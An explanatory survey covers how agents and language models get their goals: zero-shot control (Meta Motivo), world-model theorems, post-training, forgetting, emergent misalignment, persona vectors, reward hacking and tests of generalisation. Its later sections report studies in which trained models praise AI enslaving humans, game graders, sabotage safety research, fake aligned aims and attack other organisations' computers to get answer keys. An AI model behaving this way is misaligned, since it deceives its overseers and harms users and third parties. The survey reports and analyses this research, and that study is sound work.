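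Meta built a much larger system of this kind, Meta Motivo, to control a simulated human body with 23 powered parts. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues trained it on 30 million steps of simulated movement and about 29 hours of recorded human motion (*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2025). They then gave it 45 reward functions for behaviours such as jumping and moving forward. For comparison, they used a standard algorithm, TD3, to train a separate agent from scratch for each reward.

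| Method | Work for each new reward | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Full training | 249.7 |
| Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters | Compute *z* | 179.9 |
| Planner with the true dynamics | At least 30 minutes of search per episode | 178.5 |
| Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | About 12 seconds, including the episode | 151.7 |
| Diffuser, a learned planner | About 5 hours per episode | 85.3 |

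Although neither version of Meta Motivo had trained on the reward for these goals, the smaller one reached 61 percent of the specialists' performance and the larger one 72 percent. The gap was wider when the task was to reach one of 50 poses, where the smaller version succeeded 48 percent of the time and the specialists 98 percent.

The planners are closer to factored agents, since they use a separate world model to search for good actions after they receive the reward. With the true dynamics, which a real robot would not have, a planner did about 18 percent better than the small Meta Motivo but took at least 150 times as long. The same type of planner did badly with a learned model.

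The scores may also make Meta Motivo look worse than it was. Tirinzoni and colleagues asked 50 people to compare video clips of the two systems, which carried out the rewarded behaviours about equally often. The evaluators found Meta Motivo more natural in 83 percent of cases and TD3 in 4 percent. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify how to move, and TD3 often earned it with strange movements. Meta Motivo had learned how to move from training that kept it close to recorded human motion.

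Meta Motivo therefore has a built-in preference for moving like a person, whatever the reward. This helps when the user wants human movement, but it is also a part of the goal that the user can't change through the reward. The system had trouble with behaviours unlike those in the recordings, such as moving along the ground. It also had no information about objects, so it could not accept goals that involved them. *I-BFM* (2026) extends the approach by including objects in training. Its controller can carry, push or kick them in response to new rewards, without separate training for each task.

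### Getting a goal into the agent

Even a capable agent may pursue the wrong goal if *z* represents the reward badly. Systems commonly find *z* with a least-squares fit, which keeps the average squared error small across all states. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the fit can still misrepresent rewards in the few high-reward states, which matter most for choosing a policy. The agent may then follow a poor policy even though it already has a better one. The paper proposes adjusting *z* after the fit to find the better policy.

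The fit also requires a reward that the system can calculate for old experiences. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, considers rewards that are available only through interaction, such as direct feedback from a user. The agent then has nothing to fit until it has tried some behaviours, and Bagot proposes using its stored policies for this exploration. The agent still needs no new skills, but it needs time to discover what the user wants.

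Some goals can't be expressed as a fixed reward for each action. One example is the goal of taking each of two possible actions equally often, because whether an action is desirable depends on how often the agent has taken the other. The best policy is to choose at random, but *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that the standard method may produce only policies that always choose the same action.

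### Must a flexible agent contain a world model?

Successor features and forward-backward representations both predict the future in some form. By the theorem in *General agents contain world models*, so must any agent that does well at diverse enough goals. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what follows each action never change.
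- The agent accepts goals made up of a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*.
- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

The proof describes how an observer could recover the probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a door opens 70 percent of the times a robot pushes it, then shuts again. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet either by pressing a red button and then having the door open at most *k* times in 100 pushes, or by pressing a green button and then having it open more than *k* times. The robot can't influence the door, so its choice of button is a bet. Green is the better bet when *k* is small, and red becomes better at *k* = 70. An observer who sees the robot change buttons there can estimate the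 probability as 69.5 percent.

The robot doesn't have to be perfect. With *δ* = 0.1, it would still have to change buttons at 70, because the wrong button on either side of that point would reduce its chances by more than 10 percent. In general, if the true probability is *P*, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

The bet on 100 pushes has a depth of 201, so the formula guarantees an error of at most about 5 percentage points. The observer recovers a complete model of the environment by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

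The same paper tests a simplified version of the procedure on agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. At a depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's third assumption. The experiment is good evidence that the extraction procedure works, but because these agents already planned with an explicit world model, it provides little evidence about what agents without one learn in practice.

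*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the result to agents that act partly at random and to agents that can't see the whole state. It also showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

The theorem counts strongly against the idea that an agent could be good at many long tasks while knowing only separate tricks for each, because together the tricks would have to contain an accurate general model. But the theorem applies to any policy, including a look-up table, so it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan or stores it in a form that helps with a new goal.

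### Short-sighted and narrow agents

The theorem does not cover *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals that they must achieve with their next action. *General agents contain world models* proves that such an agent can be perfect without its policy revealing any of the probabilities. To open the door in one attempt, the robot needs to know only that pushing works better than pulling, not whether pushing works 70 percent of the time or 20 percent.

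An agent with one distant goal falls between these cases. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) studies how much a single optimal policy reveals about the world. It must reveal something, because each policy is optimal in only some of the possible environments, but the amount can be small. The driver's table for the station can carry at most 20,000 bits, two for each junction. Recording the travel times of all 40,000 roads, at eight bits each, would take 320,000 bits.

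An agent's value estimates can contain more information than the choices based on them. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) identifies when an agent's estimates for several goals are consistent with only one world model. It reports that agents trained on only a few goals often encode the environment's dynamics very precisely. A fairly narrow agent may therefore contain much more knowledge than its behaviour requires, at least if it stores numerical value estimates for its goals.

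Real agents also fall short of the theorem's requirement of reliability on every goal up to a given depth. Small weaknesses add up over long tasks. An agent that is 99 percent as likely as a perfect one to complete each step is only about 37 percent as likely to complete 100 steps in a row. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that as goals get deeper, the failure rate of an imperfect agent without memory or randomness eventually exceeds any fixed limit below 100 percent. They argue that such agents model only some parts of the world accurately. For example, a web agent may understand exactly how to log in and submit an order but have a completely wrong model of pages it never needs.

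Lu and colleagues replaced the single guarantee with a test for each piece of whether the agent's choices fit the true probability of one particular outcome. The tester must already know that probability, so the test can confirm what an agent knows but can't be used to learn new facts from the agent.

Even a complete model of the present environment would not prepare an agent for every change to it. Suppose a lamp and a heater always come on together. An agent can achieve any goal involving them without knowing whether the lamp triggers the heater or the heater triggers the lamp. But if someone unplugs the lamp, the agent needs to know this to predict whether the heater will still come on. *General agents contain world models* combines its theorem with an earlier one to conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

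In principle, an engineer could extract the model from an agent's policy and give it to a planner with a goal the agent was never built to accept. For the small test environments, the engineer would have to estimate 2,000 probabilities. At up to 100 questions each, that could take 200,000 questions, or about 14,000 with a more efficient search. However, the procedure requires a finite list of states, which Meta Motivo doesn't have because its body is described by 358 continuous measurements.

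## Changing what a language model aims at after training

Developers usually change a trained language model's goal by training it further. The model first learns to predict text, in a stage called *pretraining*. Predicting the end of a chemistry exercise requires some knowledge of chemistry, and predicting a villain's next line requires some representation of how villains talk. If a user types a question after this stage, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, because either can follow a question on a web page. Post-training then makes a helpful response the likely continuation.

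Pretraining and post-training adjust the same weights, so nothing in a language model's design separates its knowledge from its goal, even though it looks like a factored agent with knowledge from pretraining and a goal from post-training.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, shows how little training a new goal can take. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started with GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and trained it further in three steps:

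1. Contractors wrote good replies, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked alternative replies to about 33,000 prompts. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings.
3. The language model wrote replies to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring replies more likely.

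Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. Turning it into InstructGPT took 4.9 for the imitation step and 60 for the reinforcement learning, less than 2 percent as much in total. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They even preferred replies from a small InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion weights, to replies from the full-sized GPT-3.

GPT-3 already had much of InstructGPT's ability. When Ouyang and colleagues put examples of good replies in GPT-3's prompt, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred InstructGPT fell to 71 percent. In one example they chose to illustrate the change, a prompt in French asked for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Very little of the post-training data was in languages other than English, so InstructGPT's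 ability to use French must have come almost entirely from pretraining.

Training for the new goal made InstructGPT somewhat worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, choosing sensible endings for short passages and translating French into English. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reduced all three losses. It raised the score for choosing endings above GPT-3's, but reading comprehension and translation remained somewhat worse.

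Following instructions is also an unusual goal, because it takes other goals as input. Once the developers had changed the weights, a user could give the model a new goal, even a harmful one, with a sentence. When prompted to write toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic output than GPT-3 did.

### New ability or better odds?

Later models were also trained with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. Scores in mathematics and programming rose sharply. If this training creates new ability, post-training does more than change what the model aims at.

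*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Its measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem will usually fail on one attempt but has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256. If training raises its chance per attempt to 60 percent, the model will seem to have learned something new, even though it could already find the solution.

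The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when both had one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, the trained model solved almost nothing that its base model could not. In another experiment, success on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent at one attempt, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

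Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 hard problems that it had answered correctly and found valid reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the base model's success. They also tried *distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning. The distilled model outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts both had, so further training can add ability if it supplies new solutions. They left open whether much more reinforcement learning would also add ability.

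Some later work found that further training can enable a model to solve problems its base model could not. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three models with 7 to 9 billion weights kept their lead over their base models as the number of attempts increased, while a smaller model's lead narrowed. This is weak evidence, because the test stopped at 16 attempts and base models often need more than that to catch up. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tests the question more directly. It found that some problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others.

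A base model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails 256 times. If it had a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt, it would fail 256 times in a row about 77 percent of the time. Some of the apparently new solutions may therefore be ones the base model could already produce, but very rarely.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves simple skills and thereby builds chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 30 percent of the time. It will complete all ten about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90 percent, it will complete them about 35 percent of the time. None of the steps is new, but the model can now solve a problem that it could not solve in practice before. This is a gain in competence, because competence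 includes how much computation it takes to find an answer.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model only so much, because the model gets no useful signal from a problem it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point and proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, as a remedy. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the effect of training depends on the base model. Training makes success more reliable where the model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

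This kind of post-training partly changes what the model aims at and partly gives it practice. The practice depends on the reward, as AlphaZero's did, but the model starts with many of the skills it needs.

### How much a model forgets

Training for a new task can also damage old skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates examples. They trained a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a 7-billion-weight robot-control model on picking up a can. They then tested untrained skills, such as general knowledge, programming and, for the robot, opening and closing drawers.

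At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less, and their scores on earlier tasks hardly changed. With supervised fine-tuning, even small gains in mathematics came with large losses on other tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from how much training had changed a model's replies on the new task. They measured the change with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

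*D* = Σ *p*(*y*) ln(*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*))

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability of reply *y* before training, *q*(*y*) is its probability afterwards, and the sum covers all possible replies. If a model starts out equally likely to give either of two replies, a shift to 60 and 40 percent gives a divergence of 0.02, and a shift to 90 and 10 percent gives 0.51.

This measure accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71 percent in the language models. In the image experiment, a network had to show whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any even digit was a correct answer for an even one. If the network already answers "4" to a picture of a 4, reinforcement learning can leave that answer unchanged. Supervised examples might label every even digit "0", which is equally correct but forces a larger change.

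When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the labels that required the least change to the model, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from training the model on its own replies, which keeps its behavior close to what it was before. We don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

These results suggest that a model can learn a new task without losing much of its other skills. But the tests mostly measured skills, and a model can keep its skills while its behaviour towards users changes.

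### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each reply contained code with a security flaw and no warning about it. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on similar requests.

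It also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. In some replies it said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The researchers asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another copy of GPT-4o to judge the answers. The trained model gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful ones its developers did not want, 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this broader misbehavior *emergent misalignment*.

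Their control experiments help to identify the cause.

| Training data | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code without explanation | Misaligned answers 20% of the time |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, which the user had asked for, for example to teach security | No similar effect |
| Replies that comply with harmful requests | More compliance, but no similar broad effect |
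| Number sequences from a model under instructions to be evil | Some misaligned answers, mostly when the question resembled the training data |

The third row is the most informative because the code was the same, so learning to write it cannot have been enough to cause the wider change. The apparent intention behind the code differed, since an assistant that hides a flaw from a user is malicious, whereas one that supplies a flawed example for a class is helpful.

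The experiment shows that developers cannot count on being able to change one of a model's aims without changing others. The rates do not measure how much competence the models kept, because the researchers excluded incoherent answers.

### A different character

Narrow training may cause broad misalignment partly by eroding the good behaviour that developers instilled earlier, as the title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests. This cannot fully explain the effect, because *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* also reports it in a base model that had never been through post-training. This model answered everything in code, so the researchers had to place their questions inside a programming task, which made it harder to separate misaligned answers from insecure code. They checked by hand that the answers they counted as misaligned usually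 contained something worse than a security flaw.

Another explanation is that a model learns to imitate characters, or *personas*, during pretraining, and post-training brings out one of them as the assistant. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes this explanation, called the *persona selection model*. On this account, examples in which the assistant hides security flaws are evidence that it is a malicious or sarcastic character, which would also give bad medical advice. This fits the classroom control, in which a helpful assistant could have written the same code.

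Researchers have looked for such characters inside the network. If we treat a model's activations at any moment as the coordinates of a point, a character trait may correspond to a direction in that space. In 2025, Chen and colleagues developed a way to find these directions, which they called *persona vectors* (described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). For the trait "evil", they recorded activations while a model replied under instructions to be evil and again under instructions to be kind, then subtracted the average of the second set from the average of the first. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait, without retraining.

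*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) summarises findings that narrow training moved models along these vectors far enough to account for their broad bad behaviour. It also cites Soligo and colleagues, who argue that general misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment on a single task. A model that becomes malicious only when it writes code has to learn both to be malicious and to limit its malice to code.

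In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues strengthened individual internal features in four openly available models and got misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. Adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible, and found many stories about villains and domination. The bad character therefore seems to come from pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, and reports that separately trained models end up with almost the same internal direction.

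If this is right, retargeting a language model is easy because the model already contains many characters, and a little training can switch between them. But each character has a whole set of aims and habits, so it is hard to change one aim without changing others.

### Cheating in training

Researchers chose insecure code deliberately to train bad behaviour, but *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task, can arise by accident. For example, a model might make a program exit before the tests run so that no test can fail. Anthropic published a study of reward hacking by MacDiarmid and colleagues in November 2025. Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs* that models which learned to cheat on Anthropic's coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious actors and pretend to share their trainers' aims.

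One remedy was to describe the cheating as acceptable in the training prompt. The models still learned to cheat but did not become broadly misaligned. This method, called *inoculation prompting*, resembles the classroom control for insecure code, since both keep the behaviour but remove its bad implications.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, using 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Cheating made the model more misaligned, but a prompt stating that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" prevented this. They then tried to teach the model the same idea beforehand by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws.

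This worked by every direct measure. The model spoke well of reward hacking, defended the view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without seeing the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. A developer who relied on the model's stated opinions would have predicted that it would be less misaligned than the others.

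The link between cheating and wider misbehaviour varies in strength. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated Anthropic's study with open models and found only some misalignment, as they report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. According to Jose and Stastny, inoculation prompting made no measurable difference in those models. Another experiment found the result stated in its title, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. The outcome probably depends on the model and on what it learned before the cheating began.

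### A new goal, a new role or a new style?

A model that behaves differently after training may have changed in several ways. It may have a new goal, such as getting a high score, and choose whatever actions lead to it. It may have a new role, such as a villain, and behave in character even when there is nothing to gain. Or it may only have a new style, such as giving answers that look like its training data. All three can produce the same change in behaviour, so researchers need other tests to tell them apart, as with the agents that ran past the coin.

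| Test | New goal | New role | New style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask something that has no bearing on the suspected goal | Normal answer | Answer in character | Normal content in the new style |
| Change what the model believes will achieve the goal | Behaviour follows the belief | Little change | Little change |
| Make the question look like the training data | Little change | Little change | Much stronger effect |

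On the first test, the models trained on insecure code look more like a new role than a new goal. Their harmful answers cover many subjects and serve no common purpose, and Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as not directed at a goal. But style also matters, because misaligned answers became more frequent when the researchers required answers formatted as Python code, and they appeared even in models that had seemed unaffected. A familiar format might also bring out a character more strongly, so a result between the two columns does not rule out a role.

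Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran the second test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite messages. The first copy's documents implied that the grader, which scores the model's work, rewards a compact way of building lists in Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured how much more often the first copy used the compact form than the second. If the first used it 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points. If the model chose out of fixed habit, both copies would use it equally often and the gap would be zero.

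They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while the model's responses to other authorities changed much less. Late in training, whether the model kept a promise to a supervisor also depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The method gave sensible results on a model that other researchers had trained to cheat, whose gap rose from 33 to 86 points during that training.

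This is good evidence of a goal, because the same model behaved in opposite ways when its beliefs changed. The goal also seems to form gradually. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that models learning to program recognised the flawed reward and reasoned about exploiting it before they began to cheat regularly. These signs were correlated with misalignment on other tasks, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

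Researchers can test whether a model has taken on a consistent character by comparing its descriptions of itself with its conduct, which should match if it has. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* notes earlier evidence that the two roughly match. Researchers can also examine a model's activations. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* identifies a direction in several models' activations that corresponds to the usual helpful assistant, so movement away from it may indicate a change of character. However, *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the same trait has a different internal direction under different personas, so a detector built for the normal assistant may fail when another character has replaced it.

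A model might instead have lost some of its ability to keep characters apart, which *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) calls persona-model collapse. This would be a loss of competence. To test for it, the paper proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires in the role of other characters. If the assistant still became harmful, the change would be a switch of role rather than a collapse.

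The difference between a role and a goal matters when checking a model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers Qi, Wright and colleagues describe a large model they trained on 80 tasks with exploitable flaws. In simulations, it attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key, while the model they had started from never did. But it appeared aligned where there was no clear grader or no reward for misbehaving, and they found no sign that it would sabotage research or try to preserve itself. Eight open-ended questions were enough to reveal the villain role in GPT-4o, but they would probably have missed this model's goal because answering them earned no score.

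## How far a language model's skills carry over to new tasks

A user can give a language model a new goal in a sentence, but the model may be better at some tasks than others. A small change to a task should make little difference if the model's skills came from one general method, but it could make performance much worse if they came from practice on particular tasks. Researchers have tried to find out which explanation is closer to the truth by giving models tasks that are no harder than familiar ones but much rarer.

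### Common ciphers and rare ones

McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. To decode a shift of 13, you count back 13 places from each letter. A shift of 12 works the same way with slightly less counting, but a shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text.

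The researchers encoded one sentence twice, once by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet and once by shifting each letter 12 places. GPT-4 decoded the first version perfectly. It decoded the second as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but not the original sentence. Arithmetic produced a similar contrast. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it gave a wrong answer when it had to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31.

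GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how likely the text itself was, even when the task stayed the same.

| Task | What changed | Accuracy on the common or likely version | Accuracy on the rare or unlikely version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate English into Pig Latin, a children's code | The variant of the code | 42% | 23% |
| Decode a simple cipher | The hidden message | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a sequence of words | The correct answer | 97% | 53% |
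| Encode text with a shift of 13 | The text to encode | 21% | 11% |

The rule for reversing a sequence is the same whatever the words are, so a program that simply applied the rule would do equally well on both versions. McCoy and colleagues trace the difference to pretraining, which left the model with a tendency to write likely text. This tendency helps with most requests but causes mistakes when the correct answer is an unlikely string of words. They compare these mistakes to human back pain, which biologists attribute partly to a spine that evolved for walking on four legs.

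Some of GPT-4's competence was therefore specific to its original goal of predicting text. But it still translated 23 percent of the sentences correctly into the rare variant of Pig Latin, so it had not merely memorised common cases.

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) used shift ciphers to study *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Shift ciphers help separate reasoning from memory because a harder shift can also be a more common one. A model that counts through the alphabet and occasionally makes a mistake should do worse as the shift gets larger, so a shift of 12 should be slightly easier than 13. A model that relies on memory should do best with the shifts that appear most often in its training data, such as 13, which people on internet forums use to hide spoilers, and 1 and 3, which are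 common in tutorials. The paper identifies error-prone reasoning, memorisation and the probability of the answer as influences on accuracy.

Another way to test whether a model has learned a general method is to change a familiar rule. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) asked models to add two-digit numbers in different bases. In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9, 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over, so the last digit is 3, the 1 is carried, and the answer is 63. Anyone who understands carrying can adapt the method, and the researchers checked separately that the models knew which number came next in each base. They tested fairly common bases (8 and 16) and rare ones (9 and 11) to help separate the effects of familiarity and difficulty. The models were less accurate in the altered bases, so at least part of their skill at addition was specific to base 10.

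These experiments used models built before developers began using large amounts of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Later models have done much better on a test of the same type.

### Planning with meaningless names

Several influential studies had argued that language models could not plan. The models did solve some planning problems, but a model might solve a delivery problem because it was trained on a lot of text about trucks and parcels, not because it can search for a plan. One way to check is to replace every name in the problem, including the action "drive", the trucks and the cities, with a random string, which removes the meanings of the names but keeps the structure of the problem. A classical planner does equally well on both versions because it doesn't use the meanings of names, but some early language models solved none of the renamed problems.

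Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave 360 newly generated planning problems to models from several generations. In 2026 they extended the comparison to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The problems came from eight domains, and some were very large. In Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, problems had up to 477 blocks. Each prompt included a formal description of the problem, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

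| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the 2023 planning competition, Scorpion Maidu won the category in which any valid plan counts. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it on problems with ordinary names and almost matched it on problems with random ones. GPT-4.1 solved some problems with ordinary names but none with random ones. Corrêa and colleagues think the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 probably came from training on problems that require reasoning.

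Gemini 3.1 Pro could sometimes identify a domain from its structure alone, but memory of similar problems doesn't seem to explain its success. Its written reasoning showed that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains under random names, including Sokoban, the box-pushing game, and never recognised the other four. If it had relied on memory, renaming should have lowered its score much more in the domains it didn't recognise. The number of problems it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

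This is good evidence that recognition was not essential. It is not proof, because a model can use something it has learned without mentioning it in its written reasoning, and all eight domains were public before the experiment. Chance may also explain some of the smaller differences. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld problems with random names than with ordinary ones.

Gemini's method helps explain its strength in Blocksworld. It often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This method works for any target arrangement, so it is domain knowledge that serves many goals. It also moves each block at most twice. A plan for 477 blocks is long, but a model that uses this method needs little search to find one.

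Language models did especially well in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, one of these domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Sokoban, where some mistakes are irreversible, Gemini solved 15 and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

Gemini wrote much more intermediate reasoning on the renamed problems, even when it still found a plan, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Since competence includes how much computation a system needs, the number of problems solved overstates Gemini's competence on the renamed ones. The classical planners needed far less computation on either version. They typically took seconds on a single processor core, while the language models required large clusters of specialised chips.

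### What mathematics training does for other subjects

Developers often use mathematics to train reasoning because a program can check the answers. If this training teaches a model a general way to reason, the model should also get better at law, logic puzzles and spreadsheets.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested whether gains in mathematics carried over to other domains in more than 20 openly available reasoning models, all of which did well on recent mathematics tests. The other domains included science questions, programming, planning and logical deduction, as well as conversation and following instructions, which need little reasoning. The gains carried over in some models but not in others.

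A high score in mathematics is a poor guide to whether a model has become better at reasoning in general. Two models could improve equally at mathematics while one got better at science and the other got worse. The training method may partly explain this, since training models to imitate examples caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning did in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.

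Comparing finished models makes it hard to isolate the effect of the training subject, because their developers used different data and methods. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a more controlled experiment, which used reinforcement learning to train two base models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, on six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. This made it possible to see how training on one domain affected performance on another.

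When the training data came from a different domain, models still improved readily at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining data. The researchers infer that reasoning ability in these subjects is easier to bring out. Models did not improve as readily at logic, simulation or tables.

The results make more sense if training on mathematics improves how a model works through problems, but the model also needs knowledge of the subject. If the training taught a completely general method, such as breaking a problem into steps and checking each one, and a model needed nothing else, it should have helped with tables about as much as with science. If it taught only mathematics, it should have helped with neither. The General Problem Solver had a similar need for subject knowledge.

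The experiment also found that selecting training problems by difficulty made a model better within the training domain but reduced the benefit to other domains. Most research of this kind trains and tests models only on mathematics and programming, two of the subjects where gains come most readily, so it could easily overstate how well skills transfer.

### A general model against a hand-built strategy

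Programming contests allow a more direct comparison between general and specialised systems. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), contestants write programs that must pass hidden tests within time and memory limits. OpenAI entered the 2024 IOI with o1-ioi, which relied on a strategy its engineers had designed for the contest. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, and a separate procedure grouped them and chose which to submit.

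*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o1-ioi, using a hand-designed strategy, scored 213 points on six problems with 50 submissions. With a limit of 10,000 submissions, it scored 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI later tried its newer o3 model on the same problems without the hand-designed strategy. The model passed the gold threshold with 50 submissions and only 1,000 candidate programs per problem.

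During training, o3 developed its own ways of checking its work. One was to write a second, very simple program that tried every possibility. Such a program is too slow for the contest, but its answers on small inputs are easy to trust. If the faster program written for the contest gives a different answer, at least one of the two has a mistake.

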